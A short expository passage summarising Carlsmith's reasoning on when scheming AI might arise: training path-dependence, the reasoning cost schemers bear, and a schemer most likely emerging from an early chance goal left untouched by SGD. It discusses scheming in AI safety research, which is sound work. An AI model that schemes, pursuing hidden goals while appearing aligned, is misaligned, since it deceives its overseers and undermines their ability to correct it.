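Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes matters, and that scheming is more likely if it does. When he compares only the models' final properties, he thinks the extra reasoning schemers must do counts against them. He therefore expects that a schemer, if one arises, will most likely come from a goal that arose by chance early in training and was then under no pressure from SGD to change.
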